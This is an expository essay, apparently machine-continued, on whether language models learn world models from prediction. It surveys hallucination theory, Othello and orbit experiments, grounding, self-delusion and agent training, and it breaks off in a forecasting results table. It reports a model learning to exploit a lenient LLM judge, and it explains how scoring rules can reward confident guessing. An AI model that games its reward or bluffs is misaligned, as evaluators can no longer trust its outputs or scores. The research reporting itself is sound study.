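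Tracking events lowers a model's loss. Suppose a launch has a 60% chance of success, and three reporters cover it independently, each getting the result right 90% of the time. Before reading any of the reports, a model should expect the third to report a success with a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If the first two reported a success, the launch very probably succeeded (99%), and the model should raise its prediction for the third report to 0.89. The reports tend to agree because the same launch caused them, so a model that works out what happened at the launch will predict the third report better, although it has never observed a launch.

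When reporters share a source of error, predicting what they will say differs from predicting what happened. If all three reporters copy a single press release that is right 90% of the time, the third report is certain to match the first two. A perfect text predictor therefore gives a matching report a probability of 1, although the chance that the launch succeeded is only 93%. The model only needs to know what was in the press release to predict the third report.

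Unreported events distort the text even when every article is accurate. If 60 of a company's 100 launches succeed, and it announces every success but only half of its failures, it publishes 60 reports of success and 20 of failure. A text predictor trained on those reports learns that 75% of launches succeed, when the true rate is 60%. It can't correct for the missing reports unless other text indicates that they are missing.

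The order of the training text matters too. Developers don't usually train a model on documents in the order people wrote them, so it may read about a launch's failure before the optimistic preview. A model that predicts old news stories well may have already read the result elsewhere.

Some facts never appear in any text. If nobody wrote down what a woman in Lyon had for breakfast on 3 May, a model can guess bread, but training it on more text won't show whether the guess is right. Private facts like this are central to a mathematical result about why language models make things up.

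### Falsehoods from true text

The articles in the launch example were too optimistic, but a model trained to predict text can be expected to state falsehoods even if everything it learned from was true, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) showed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

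Their proof divides all plausible pieces of text into valid ones, V, and errors, E. It assumes that the training text contains no errors. The model's error rate is then the probability that a piece of text it generates belongs to E. Kalai and colleagues compare this with how well the model would do at a different task, telling valid text from errors. In that task, half of the items come from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. An item counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is

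error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to items above the threshold and how often such items occur in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues compare this to checking whether a forecaster's average chance of rain matches the fraction of wet days. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if the model gave too much or too little probability to items above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would reduce its loss.

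The bound follows from the two ways to misclassify an item. If the model puts an error above the threshold, it will generate that error with probability greater than 1/|E|. If it puts valid text below the threshold, it has given that text too little probability, and a calibrated model must have given the missing probability to other items below the threshold. When there are far more possible errors than valid items, most of that probability must go to errors. The bound has a factor of 2 because errors and valid items each make up half of the classification task.

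A birthday question with a fixed answer format has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misclassifies 20% of items and δ is 0.02, it must give wrong answers at least 37% of the time (0.40 − 2/364 − 0.02).

This bound is only informative if one knows the misclassification rate. A second theorem replaces that rate with something one can count, for facts that follow no pattern. Let s be the fraction of the N training examples whose question the text answers exactly once. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

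error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the fraction of a sample seen exactly once. If many birthdays appear only once in the text, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model can only guess those. With s = 20%, perfect calibration and 100 million examples, the bound is about 18%. With a million examples it is under 8%, because the third term is much larger.

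The theorem doesn't cover every falsehood. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the argument, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about systematic matters such as arithmetic, or about facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to books and articles, which models at the time were notorious for inventing. Some mistakes come from a poor model instead of missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 said there were either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". A related model that spelled the word out letter by letter got it right.

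A model can be calibrated about a fact that follows no pattern and still state it wrongly. A model with no information about someone's birthday is calibrated if it gives each date a probability of 1/365, but if it then picks a date and writes it as a fact, it will nearly always be wrong. "I don't know" would be true, but that answer is rare in the training text because people seldom write about birthdays they don't know. Training on outcomes wouldn't reveal an unrecorded birthday either. However, a forecaster reports a low probability for each date, whereas a text predictor's uncertainty may show only when someone asks the same question several times and gets different answers.

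Kalai and colleagues stress that this problem is inevitable only for a calibrated model that has just been pretrained. A program with a database of answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never invent a birthday. A language model could be trained with rewards to admit ignorance too, but developers often test models in a way that encourages guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, then awarding one point for a right answer and deducting nine for a wrong one. An answer given with 80% confidence would then score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, and "I don't know" would score zero.

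So a goal isn't enough to make a model truthful. If a wrong answer scores no lower than an honest "I don't know", a model whose only goal is the highest score should always guess.

### Board games as worlds

Unlike birthdays, board games have patterns a model can discover, and researchers have used these games to test whether a network that predicts a sequence also learns what produces it.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million legal but random games of Othello, in which players trap and flip each other's discs. The model saw only lists of moves, with one token for each of 60 squares, and was given no information about the board or the rules. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The model wasn't just remembering games, because the rate was still 0.02%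 when Li and colleagues removed from the training set all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained a probe, a small second network, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. Its error rate was as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% when they did the same with an untrained model. They could also control the model's predicted moves by changing the internal activity so that the probe would read a slightly different board, which means the model was using the information as well as storing it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a simpler probe also works if it classifies pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

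Later work has mostly supported this reading. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven kinds of model, including larger ones such as LLaMA-2, and reported more direct evidence that they learn the layout of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the Othello results as evidence that a language model can track a changing state.

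Othello is an unusually easy case, though. The tokens are the moves themselves, so no reporter can get them wrong or leave one out, and the list of moves fully determines the board. The experiments refute the idea that predicting tokens can only yield surface correlations, but they provide little evidence about how well a model can recover events from incomplete and biased text.

### Planets without gravity

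Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets very accurately because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the law of gravity.

They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around suns, turned the positions into tokens and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect match). They then trained it further on a small sample of the forces acting on planets in our own solar system. A network that had learned Newton's law should have been able to predict the remaining forces from that sample, but this one predicted them poorly.

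Next, they trained the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fit its predictions. In Newton's formula, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's formula each time.

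They also returned to Othello to test how a model learns something new. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model on a few labelled games. A model that relies on the board position should give the same label to two games that reach the same board by different moves. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.703 with pretraining and 0.708 without it. Pretraining lowered its score for telling different boards apart from 0.843 to 0.624. For four other types of network, pretraining improved the first score but lowered the second.

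When Vafa and colleagues trained models to draw the whole board, the drawings often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The models had recovered enough of the board to predict the next token. This makes sense because a transformer has access to every earlier move each time it makes a prediction. It can compute what it needs for each move as it goes, so it doesn't need a single board that serves every purpose.

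The two sets of Othello results are compatible. Li and colleagues showed that the model contains information about the board and uses it to choose legal moves. Vafa and colleagues showed that the model doesn't readily build on that information when it has to learn something else. Knowing where the discs are would help a person with both tasks.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the coordinates were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. Even after 20 billion tokens, it represented space only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86. It could hardly have learned how gravity depends on distance without a reliable way to measure distance.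 Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the inputs during training so that the networks learned to recover from small errors, which would otherwise have sent the predicted planets into the sun.

What these networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they were given. A network given 100 positions represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). A network given only two represented the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Yet the 100-position network, the one more like Kepler, made more accurate predictions.

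This is a real but limited advance on the 2025 result. Liu and colleagues tried two positions because they already knew that, under Newton's laws, two positions are enough to determine the next one over short intervals. Someone looking for an unknown law wouldn't have that hint. Gravity also had the same strength in all their simulations, so the force depended only on where the planet was, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the masses. Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from probing for force inside the network, which can't show whether the network would use that information to learn a new task.

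Sutton's contrast between people and events doesn't explain any of these failures, because the networks did learn from events. The tokens recorded where the simulated planets went, not human opinions, and every prediction was corrected against the planets' positions. But a record of undisturbed orbits gives a learner little reason to prefer gravity to ellipses. The two would lead to different predictions if a passing star pulled a planet off course, or if someone could push it, but nothing like that happened in the data. A world model in the full sense has to predict the results of actions, which ellipses alone can't do.

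*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) makes the related argument that next-token prediction models observations rather than the underlying state of the world. In its experiment, language models and an agent with an explicit world model received the same written rules. The agent planned more reliably, while the language models made invalid moves and lost track of the state. The paper calls the experiment an illustrative case study and warns against drawing general conclusions from it. The argument also applies to video, since a network that predicts the next frame is predicting observations too.

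### The grounding debate

A network might contain a perfect map of an Othello board without the map being about a board, or about anything. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem. The problem is what gives symbols meaning in a system that only relates them to other symbols. Harnad compared it to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese.

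In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people exchanging messages over it. The octopus handles small talk well. But when the other islander, chased by a bear and holding some sticks, asks for advice, the octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

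The example combines two questions. The first is whether the octopus would give useful advice, which depends on what it has read. If the islanders had exchanged hundreds of accounts of meeting bears, the octopus might well predict a reply that works, just as a model can predict a third report from the first two. The second is whether its reply would be about bears, which better advice wouldn't settle.

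The functional account of error gives Sutton some support here. If pretraining gives a network only the function of predicting text, then a network that correctly expects nine in ten articles to predict a successful launch is performing its function, no matter how many launches fail. Its output can be false as a statement about launches, but it is not an error by the standard the network was trained on, as it would be for a forecaster trained on launch outcomes.

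Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that prediction does not require grounding, which they define as tying symbols, consistently and causally, to things outside the symbols. They hold that intelligence consists of motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience, and that all of these except prediction require grounding. Their main evidence for this exception is that language models can pass the Turing test. They also claim that ungrounded statistics can predict any digital signal.

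The Turing test is weak evidence for such a broad claim. It measures whether a machine's replies resemble a person's, so passing it shows only that a model can predict what people would say. Passing also can't show that a model does this without grounding if text can provide grounding, and Ma and Narayanan leave that possibility open in their main argument.

They are right that a program can extrapolate a column of numbers without any sign that the numbers are temperatures. But the numbers have to come from somewhere, and if the thermometer sticks at 20 degrees, the program will learn to predict 20 degrees whatever the weather. To learn about the weather, a program needs a working causal link to it, even if it doesn't need to understand what weather is. Text can be part of such a link. Most people know about rocket failures only from the news, and their beliefs are still about rockets. Unlike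 a model in pretraining, though, people can usually check a suspicious report in other ways.

Ma and Narayanan are close to Sutton on motivation. They argue that a purely predictive model cannot rank some states above others without outside feedback. They count human ratings as such feedback, but a rater who believes the press release will reward a model for repeating it.

Ma and Narayanan also think that understanding causes requires interaction, although the environment can be entirely digital, such as the internet. They argue that without interaction, a program could predict patterns but couldn't generalise beyond its training. Liu and colleagues' network with two positions is a partial counterexample, since it came to represent force without interacting with the planets, but only after people had restricted its input.

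### Rewards and observed events

A method can use a reward whether or not its target is an observed event. Both of Sutton's objections apply to pretraining, which uses no reward and corrects the model against what people wrote. Training on human ratings adds a reward, but the corrections still come from people rather than from observed events.

In next-state prediction, a model predicts how its environment will respond to its action, then learns from the actual response without any reward. In outcome-trained forecasting, a model estimates the probability of an event and is rewarded based on how close the estimate was to what happened, for example with the negative Brier score.

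The table shows where each method usually belongs, but there are exceptions. When pretraining includes a log of temperatures, the next token in the log records an observed event. A forecaster can also learn without a reward if outcomes directly correct its probabilities, as in the rain program.

| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Target is what people write or approve of | Pretraining: predict the next token of existing text | Training on human ratings: produce answers that people rate highly |
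| Target is an observed event | Next-state prediction: predict what the environment returns after an action | Outcome-trained forecasting: give probabilities that score well against what happened |

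## Learning from the consequences of one's own actions

To learn by next-state prediction, a model has to take actions itself. Records of other people's actions and their results are much easier to collect, but a model often can't learn the same thing from them, because people choose their actions for reasons that the records leave out.

Suppose a taxi driver can reach the airport by the main road, which takes 15 minutes when clear and 60 when blocked, or by side streets, which always take 30. The main road is blocked on 40% of days. The driver listens to the traffic report and takes the main road only when it is clear. A learner who sees the driver's routes and times but never hears the report finds that the main road always took 15 minutes. If the learner takes it every day, the journey averages 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 60 = 33 minutes, which is slower than the side streets.

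The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(outcome | action) is the probability of an outcome when somebody happened to take the action. P(outcome | do(action)) is its probability if one takes the action regardless of what usually leads people to take it. The main road takes an average of 15 minutes in the driver's records, but 33 minutes under do(main road). Ten more years of records from the same driver would not remove this discrepancy, but hearing the traffic report would.

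This is a good reason for Sutton's demand that a learner see the consequences of its own actions. The rain program doesn't need to, because it only observes the weather, which nobody chooses.

Another weakness of copying a demonstrator is that small mistakes compound. Suppose a model copies each step correctly 99% of the time, but its first mistake puts it in a situation the demonstrator never faced, and it can't recover. On a 50-step task, it will spend an average of about 11 steps off course, compared with 0.5 if each mistake affected only its own step. Doubling the task to 100 steps raises the average to 37. During pretraining, a language model that wrongly predicts "Sydney" still receives "Canberra" as its next input, but when it generates text, "Sydney" stays in the context and the model has to continue from there.

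One remedy is DAgger, a 2011 algorithm in which the learner acts and an expert then says what they would have done in the situations the learner reached. This deals with unfamiliar situations, but a model can go wrong even if it has learned to predict the expert perfectly.

### Delusions in sequence models

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include the arrangement. It becomes a perfect predictor of the expert, giving each box a 0.5 probability of being opened and correctly predicting a prize once the expert has opened box 1.

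Now the model has to choose. It picks at random from its own predictions and opens box 1. If it treats this choice as it treated the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1.

The model is now certain of a prize, and it would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2. Its choice was a guess, so it should have learned nothing from it:

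P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 0.5.

Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence about the arrangement because the arrangement caused it, but the arrangement has no connection to the model's choice.

Finding a frog would soon refute the model here. With noisier evidence, the delusion can survive failure. In a second example, there are five slot machines, and the best one pays out 75% of the time while the others pay out 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that doesn't know which is best starts by giving each a probability of 20%. It tries machine 3 and wins nothing, which should lower its belief that machine 3 is the best:

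(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.08.

But if it also counts its own choice as the expert's, the result is

(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33.

So the loss has raised the probability the model assigns to machine 3, and a second loss would raise it to 0.5. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls with each method. The deluded model settled on the best machine in only one run, while the model that treated its choices as interventions was mostly pulling the best machine by the end of all three. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the difference.

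For a language model, the hidden information is whatever the writer knew or intended. People who write that cheeseburgers are on the menu have usually seen the menu. If a chatbot makes up that sentence and then reads it back as if such a person had written it, it treats its own invention as evidence that cheeseburgers are on the menu. Ortega and colleagues open with an invented conversation in which a fast-food chatbot keeps returning to cheeseburgers although the customer has told it twice that the menu is tacos. They also warn that a model retrained on web text containing its own output would confirm its own biases. They expect the problem to be small when the context reveals the hidden information, as it would if the menu were in the prompt.

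It helps to have the model make its own choice during training and the expert then reveal what they would have chosen. More demonstrations or a larger model don't help. The training procedure penalises the model according to the probability it gave to the expert's choice, but leaves the model's own choice in the history, so the model learns that its past choices carry no information about the hidden arrangement. This resembles DAgger, but here the expert has to know something that the learner can't see. Recordings can't replace the expert, because when the model departs from a recording, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next under the same arrangement.

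Reinforcement learning normally avoids the delusion because it treats the learner's actions as choices, not as evidence. The argument therefore applies most directly to models trained only by imitation. The general lesson, as Ortega and colleagues put it, is that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects".

### Early experience

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, train language models on those effects without using rewards. One of their examples is a model learning to book flights on the web. If it only sees successful bookings, it never sees the error message that follows an invalid date. Their method lets it make the mistake and read the message:

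1. Collect demonstrations of the task, and split them into situations and the actions the expert took.
2. In each situation, generate several other actions, carry out each one and record what the environment returns.
3. Train the model on these results.

The third step has two versions. In implicit world modelling, the model is given a situation and an action and learns to predict the resulting text, with the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. It then trains on the expert's actions as usual. In self-reflection, the model is given the expert's action, the alternatives and the results of each, and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. For example, it might explain that the red shirt costs $30, which is over the customer's $20 limit. The model then learns to produce both the explanation and the expert's action from the situation alone.

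In one task from ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, the model must put two books on a bed and is standing at a desk with three books on it. The expert picks one up. If the model examines a drawer instead, the recorded result is "Nothing happens." If it checks its inventory, the result is that it isn't carrying anything. The ALFWorld data contains 189,279 examples, made up of 21,031 expert actions and eight alternatives to each.

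For world modelling in ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues drew the eight alternatives at random from the list of permitted actions instead of having the model choose them. This helps with learning about consequences, since a random action can't depend on anything hidden. In other environments, the model proposed at least some of the alternatives itself.

They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion weights in eight environments. The main baseline was imitation of the same demonstrations with the same number of training updates. Both methods beat it in every environment with every model, by 0.6 to 18.4 percentage points. The results below are for the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B. They are percentages of tasks completed, except for SearchQA, where the score measures overlap with the correct answer.

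| Environment | Untrained | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory experiments) | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
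| SearchQA (answering by searching) | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (using websites) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Self-reflection helped most where a plan had to satisfy several constraints at once, as in TravelPlanner. World modelling did well in WebShop, where the same click reliably leads to the same kind of page. On ALFWorld tasks unlike those in training, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 63.3% to 78.1%, a larger gain than on familiar tasks.

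Two other baselines help explain the gains. When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, its success rate in WebShop fell to 25.0%, well below plain imitation. When it learned only to prefer the expert's action to the alternatives, it reached 53.1% before training collapsed. Learning which actions the expert did not choose therefore helps somewhat, but seeing what those actions led to helps more.

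Zhang and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, with rewards for completing tasks, in three of the environments. Models that had trained on early experience stayed ahead. In WebShop, Llama-3.1-8B completed 91.4% of tasks when reinforcement learning followed world modelling, 80.5% when it followed imitation, and 0.8% when it followed neither. The last result fits Patel's argument that a system needs a reasonable start before rewards can help it. But Qwen-2.5-7B, which also completed only 0.8% of WebShop tasks before training, reached 64.8% through reinforcement learning alone, so a low initial success rate doesn't always prevent rewards from helping.

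### Rewards for accurate predictions

Early experience still depends on an expert, and it trains the model to reproduce the exact wording of what the environment returned. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) removes both features. The model attempts tasks by itself, and the researchers record what followed each action. In training, the model reads the history and an action, reasons about what will happen, and writes down its prediction. An embedding model, a network that turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, then compares the prediction with what really came back:

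distance = 1 − cosine similarity.

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. In ALFWorld, the reward is 1 if the distance is below 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so a similarity of 0.85 earns the reward and one of 0.75 doesn't. The model makes eight predictions for each example, and training increases the probability of those that scored above the average of the eight.

The update does use a reward, but for accurate predictions rather than for completing the task. The agent can't make prediction easier by seeking out a dark room, because its actions were chosen before training began. It can still make its predictions vague, and the researchers warn that too lenient a threshold encourages generic descriptions that would fit almost any outcome.

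They also tried a large language model as judge in place of the embedding model, but it was unreliable. It sometimes gave high scores to predictions that showed no real understanding of how the environment worked, and the model in training learned to exploit this. In ALFWorld, the untrained model completed 13.0% of tasks. Training with the embedding model raised this to 32.6%. Training with the judge resulted in 3.6% when it scored predictions between 0 and 1, and 14.5% when it gave only a pass or a fail. Although the judge was given the true result, the model was still rewarded for whatever the judge scored highly, and human ratings have the same weakness.

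An embedding model can also miss an important detail, such as a wrong field in a customer's record, so for replies from software tools the researchers measured word overlap instead. Two people also checked predictions without knowing which model had made them, and accepted only those that got everything needed for the task right. The share they accepted rose from 11% to 67% in ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% in τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks. So the model did learn more than how to score well with the embedding model.

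The next table shows the percentage of tasks the models completed. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B for ALFWorld and the more capable Qwen3-8B for τ²-Bench.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Predicting the exact text of the next state | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Rewards for accurate predictions | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Rewards for completing tasks | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Rewards for accurate predictions, then for completing tasks | 87.9 | 43.7 |

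Practice in the required format doesn't explain the gain from accurate predictions. A model that trained on the same data but earned rewards only for well-formed answers scored only 15.1% in ALFWorld. Better predictions also cut the share of invalid calls to software tools in τ²-Bench from 24.9% to 8.8%.

A model's own experience can be poor material to learn from, though. In ALFWorld, 43.2% of the untrained model's actions were invalid, and the researchers had to remove most of the examples that were easy to predict. Without this filter, the success rate fell to 2.9%. Removing the filter did much less harm when they used scripted actions, none of which were invalid.

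The same researchers repeated the early-experience experiments and found much smaller gains. In ALFWorld, imitation reached 82.5%, world modelling 83.1% and self-reflection 83.3%. In τ²-Bench, world modelling was slightly worse than imitation. The main difference in ALFWorld seems to be the baseline. On familiar tasks, Zhang and colleagues' imitation model completed 78.1% with Qwen-2.5-7B, while the imitation model in the repeat completed 84.9%, which is above Zhang and colleagues' world-modelling result of 82.8%. Better-tuned imitation may therefore provide some of the original advantage. The researchers were comparing a rival method with their own, but that doesn't explain why the imitation baseline did so well. Overall, there is good evidence that models benefit from seeing the consequences of actions, but the size of the benefit over careful imitation is uncertain.

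### Where goals come back in

In implicit world modelling, the model learns about consequences through an update that compares the reply it predicted with the actual one. That update would be the same whether or not the reply helped with the task. The rats did the same kind of learning when they linked two neutral sounds. Learning of this kind counts against the view that all learning needs a goal.

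Goals enter the procedure at other points. The demonstrations determine which situations the model explores, and they come from somebody who was trying to complete a task. For Tau-Bench, Zhang and colleagues generated the demonstrations with a stronger model and kept only those that had earned the full reward. For SearchQA, they kept only those that ended in the right answer. Training on the expert's actions teaches the model what to do, and self-reflection goes further because the model is told in advance that the expert's action was the better one. In WebShop, even the next state can contain a trace of the reward. One recorded description of the page after a purchase mentions a displayed reward score but doesn't give the number.

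Reinforcement World Model Learning doesn't use an expert, but people still chose the tasks, and the training data came from the model's attempts to complete them. Developers had also already trained both models to follow instructions. That helps to explain why learning to predict could raise ALFWorld success from 13.0% to 32.6% before any reward for success. The prompt specified the goal, and the model had now learned more about how to reach it. This resembles the latent learning of Tolman and Honzik's rats.

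These methods therefore fit Sutton's design for an agent, which learns its transition model without reward. They don't meet his demand for continual learning, because the weights stop changing when training ends. The events they learn from are also rather limited. All the environments are programs, and about 40% of the replies the model learned to predict in τ²-Bench came from a language model playing the customer. For those replies, predicting what will happen next is the same as predicting what a customer would say, and the same would be true with live users.

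### Capable agents and world models

So far, the models have learned about consequences because somebody trained them to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach enough different goals must have learned the consequences of its actions, however it was trained.

The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the state fully and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes don't change over time. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the store room and then finding an engineer, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, the agent's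 chance must be at least 90% of the best possible.

The proof recovers the world model from the agent's choices. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time. A robot will press it ten times and must choose whether to aim for more than six openings or for six or fewer. A competent robot chooses the first, which has a 65% chance. If the dividing line moves up to seven, "more than seven" has only a 38% chance, so the robot switches to "seven or fewer". An observer can infer from the switching point that the door opens about 70% of the time, without looking inside the robot.

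If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for goals of depth 101. For an agent that does only half as well as a perfect one at depth 101, the error is still at most 0.10. Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states. This version recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

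The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can perform perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. This agrees with Butlin's emphasis on later benefits, since an agent that never has to act for a later step has less need to know where its actions lead. The assumption that the agent sees its whole environment is more restrictive, because few real agents do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of their environment.

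If language models trained with rewards can reach a wide enough range of goals, the theorem implies that they have learned what their actions do, even though their training began with text. But the theorem requires success relative to the best possible agent on a whole family of goals, and success on a set of benchmarks does not meet that condition. The theorem also shows only that the agent's choices contain information about what its actions do, not that the agent uses it to plan.

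The theorem also doesn't establish the converse, that an agent with a world model can reach many goals. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may know how its environment works and still fail because it plans badly. A person can have an accurate model of a city's roads without having a destination or being able to plan a good route to one. The theorem also doesn't show whether an agent needs goals to learn a world model.

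In ALFWorld, after training only to predict accurately, the model got the next state right about two-thirds of the time by the human checkers' strict standard, but it completed only a third of the tasks. Its remaining prediction errors probably caused some of those failures. But the same model completed 87.9% of the tasks once it was also rewarded for success, so much of what it lacked was skill in choosing actions.

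## Training language models on how real events turned out

The agents in ALFWorld and τ²-Bench learned the consequences of their actions inside a program. Correcting a language model against events in the wider world is slower, because someone has to wait for the events to happen. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) avoided the wait by using past events. They hid everything published after a certain date, asked the model for a forecast as of that date, and rewarded it according to what happened next.

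### Forecasting events that have already happened

The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze a collection of news articles at a cut-off date, and use it to generate a yes-or-no question about an event whose outcome became known later.
2. Give the model the question and information from before the cut-off. It reasons in writing and ends with a probability.
3. Have a second language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, read later articles and establish whether the event happened. This model never sees the forecast, and its weights stay fixed. Discard the question if the answer is unclear.
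4. Reward the first model with the log score, which is ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it didn't, where p is the forecast.

Like the Brier score, the log score is a proper scoring rule. Someone who thinks an event has a probability of 0.7 and says so has an expected score of

0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61.

Reporting 0.9 would lower this to −0.76, and reporting 0.5 would lower it to −0.69. In general, if the forecaster believes q and reports p, the expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (q − p) / (p(1 − p)), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it, so the expected score is highest at p = q.

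The model makes four attempts at each question, and the training procedure compares each reward with the average of the four. Suppose the forecasts are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the event happens. The rewards are −1.20, −0.69, −0.51 and −0.22, and their average is −0.66. The forecast of 0.8 scored 0.44 above average, so the procedure makes the reasoning that led to it more likely. It makes the reasoning that led to 0.3 less likely. If the event had not happened, the procedure would have done the reverse.

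The usual version of this procedure, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This can stop a proper scoring rule from favouring accurate probabilities. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 80% of the time, and the model makes two forecasts, 0.8 and 0.9. Without the division, the forecast of 0.9 scores 0.02 below the group's average in the long run, so training favours 0.8. With the division, the higher-scoring forecast for each event gets 1 and the other gets −1, however large the difference. The forecast of 0.9 scores higher whenever the event happens, so it averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and training favours overconfidence. *AlphaBet* (2026) credits Bereket and Leskovec with showing in 2025 that the division can have this effect. Turtel and colleagues left the division out.

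### Better than a coin, and perhaps than a base rate

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion weights, on 5,120 questions. They tested it on 500 more questions generated in the same way and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. All the test forecasts were dated later than the training ones.

The table shows Brier scores and calibration errors, and lower is better for both. To compute the calibration error, one sorts forecasts into ten groups by probability and compares each group's average forecast with the fraction of its events that happened. If a group's forecasts average 80% but only 60% of the events happen, its error is 0.2.

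| Forecaster | Metaculus: Brier | Metaculus: calibration error | Generated: Brier | Generated: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| The same, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
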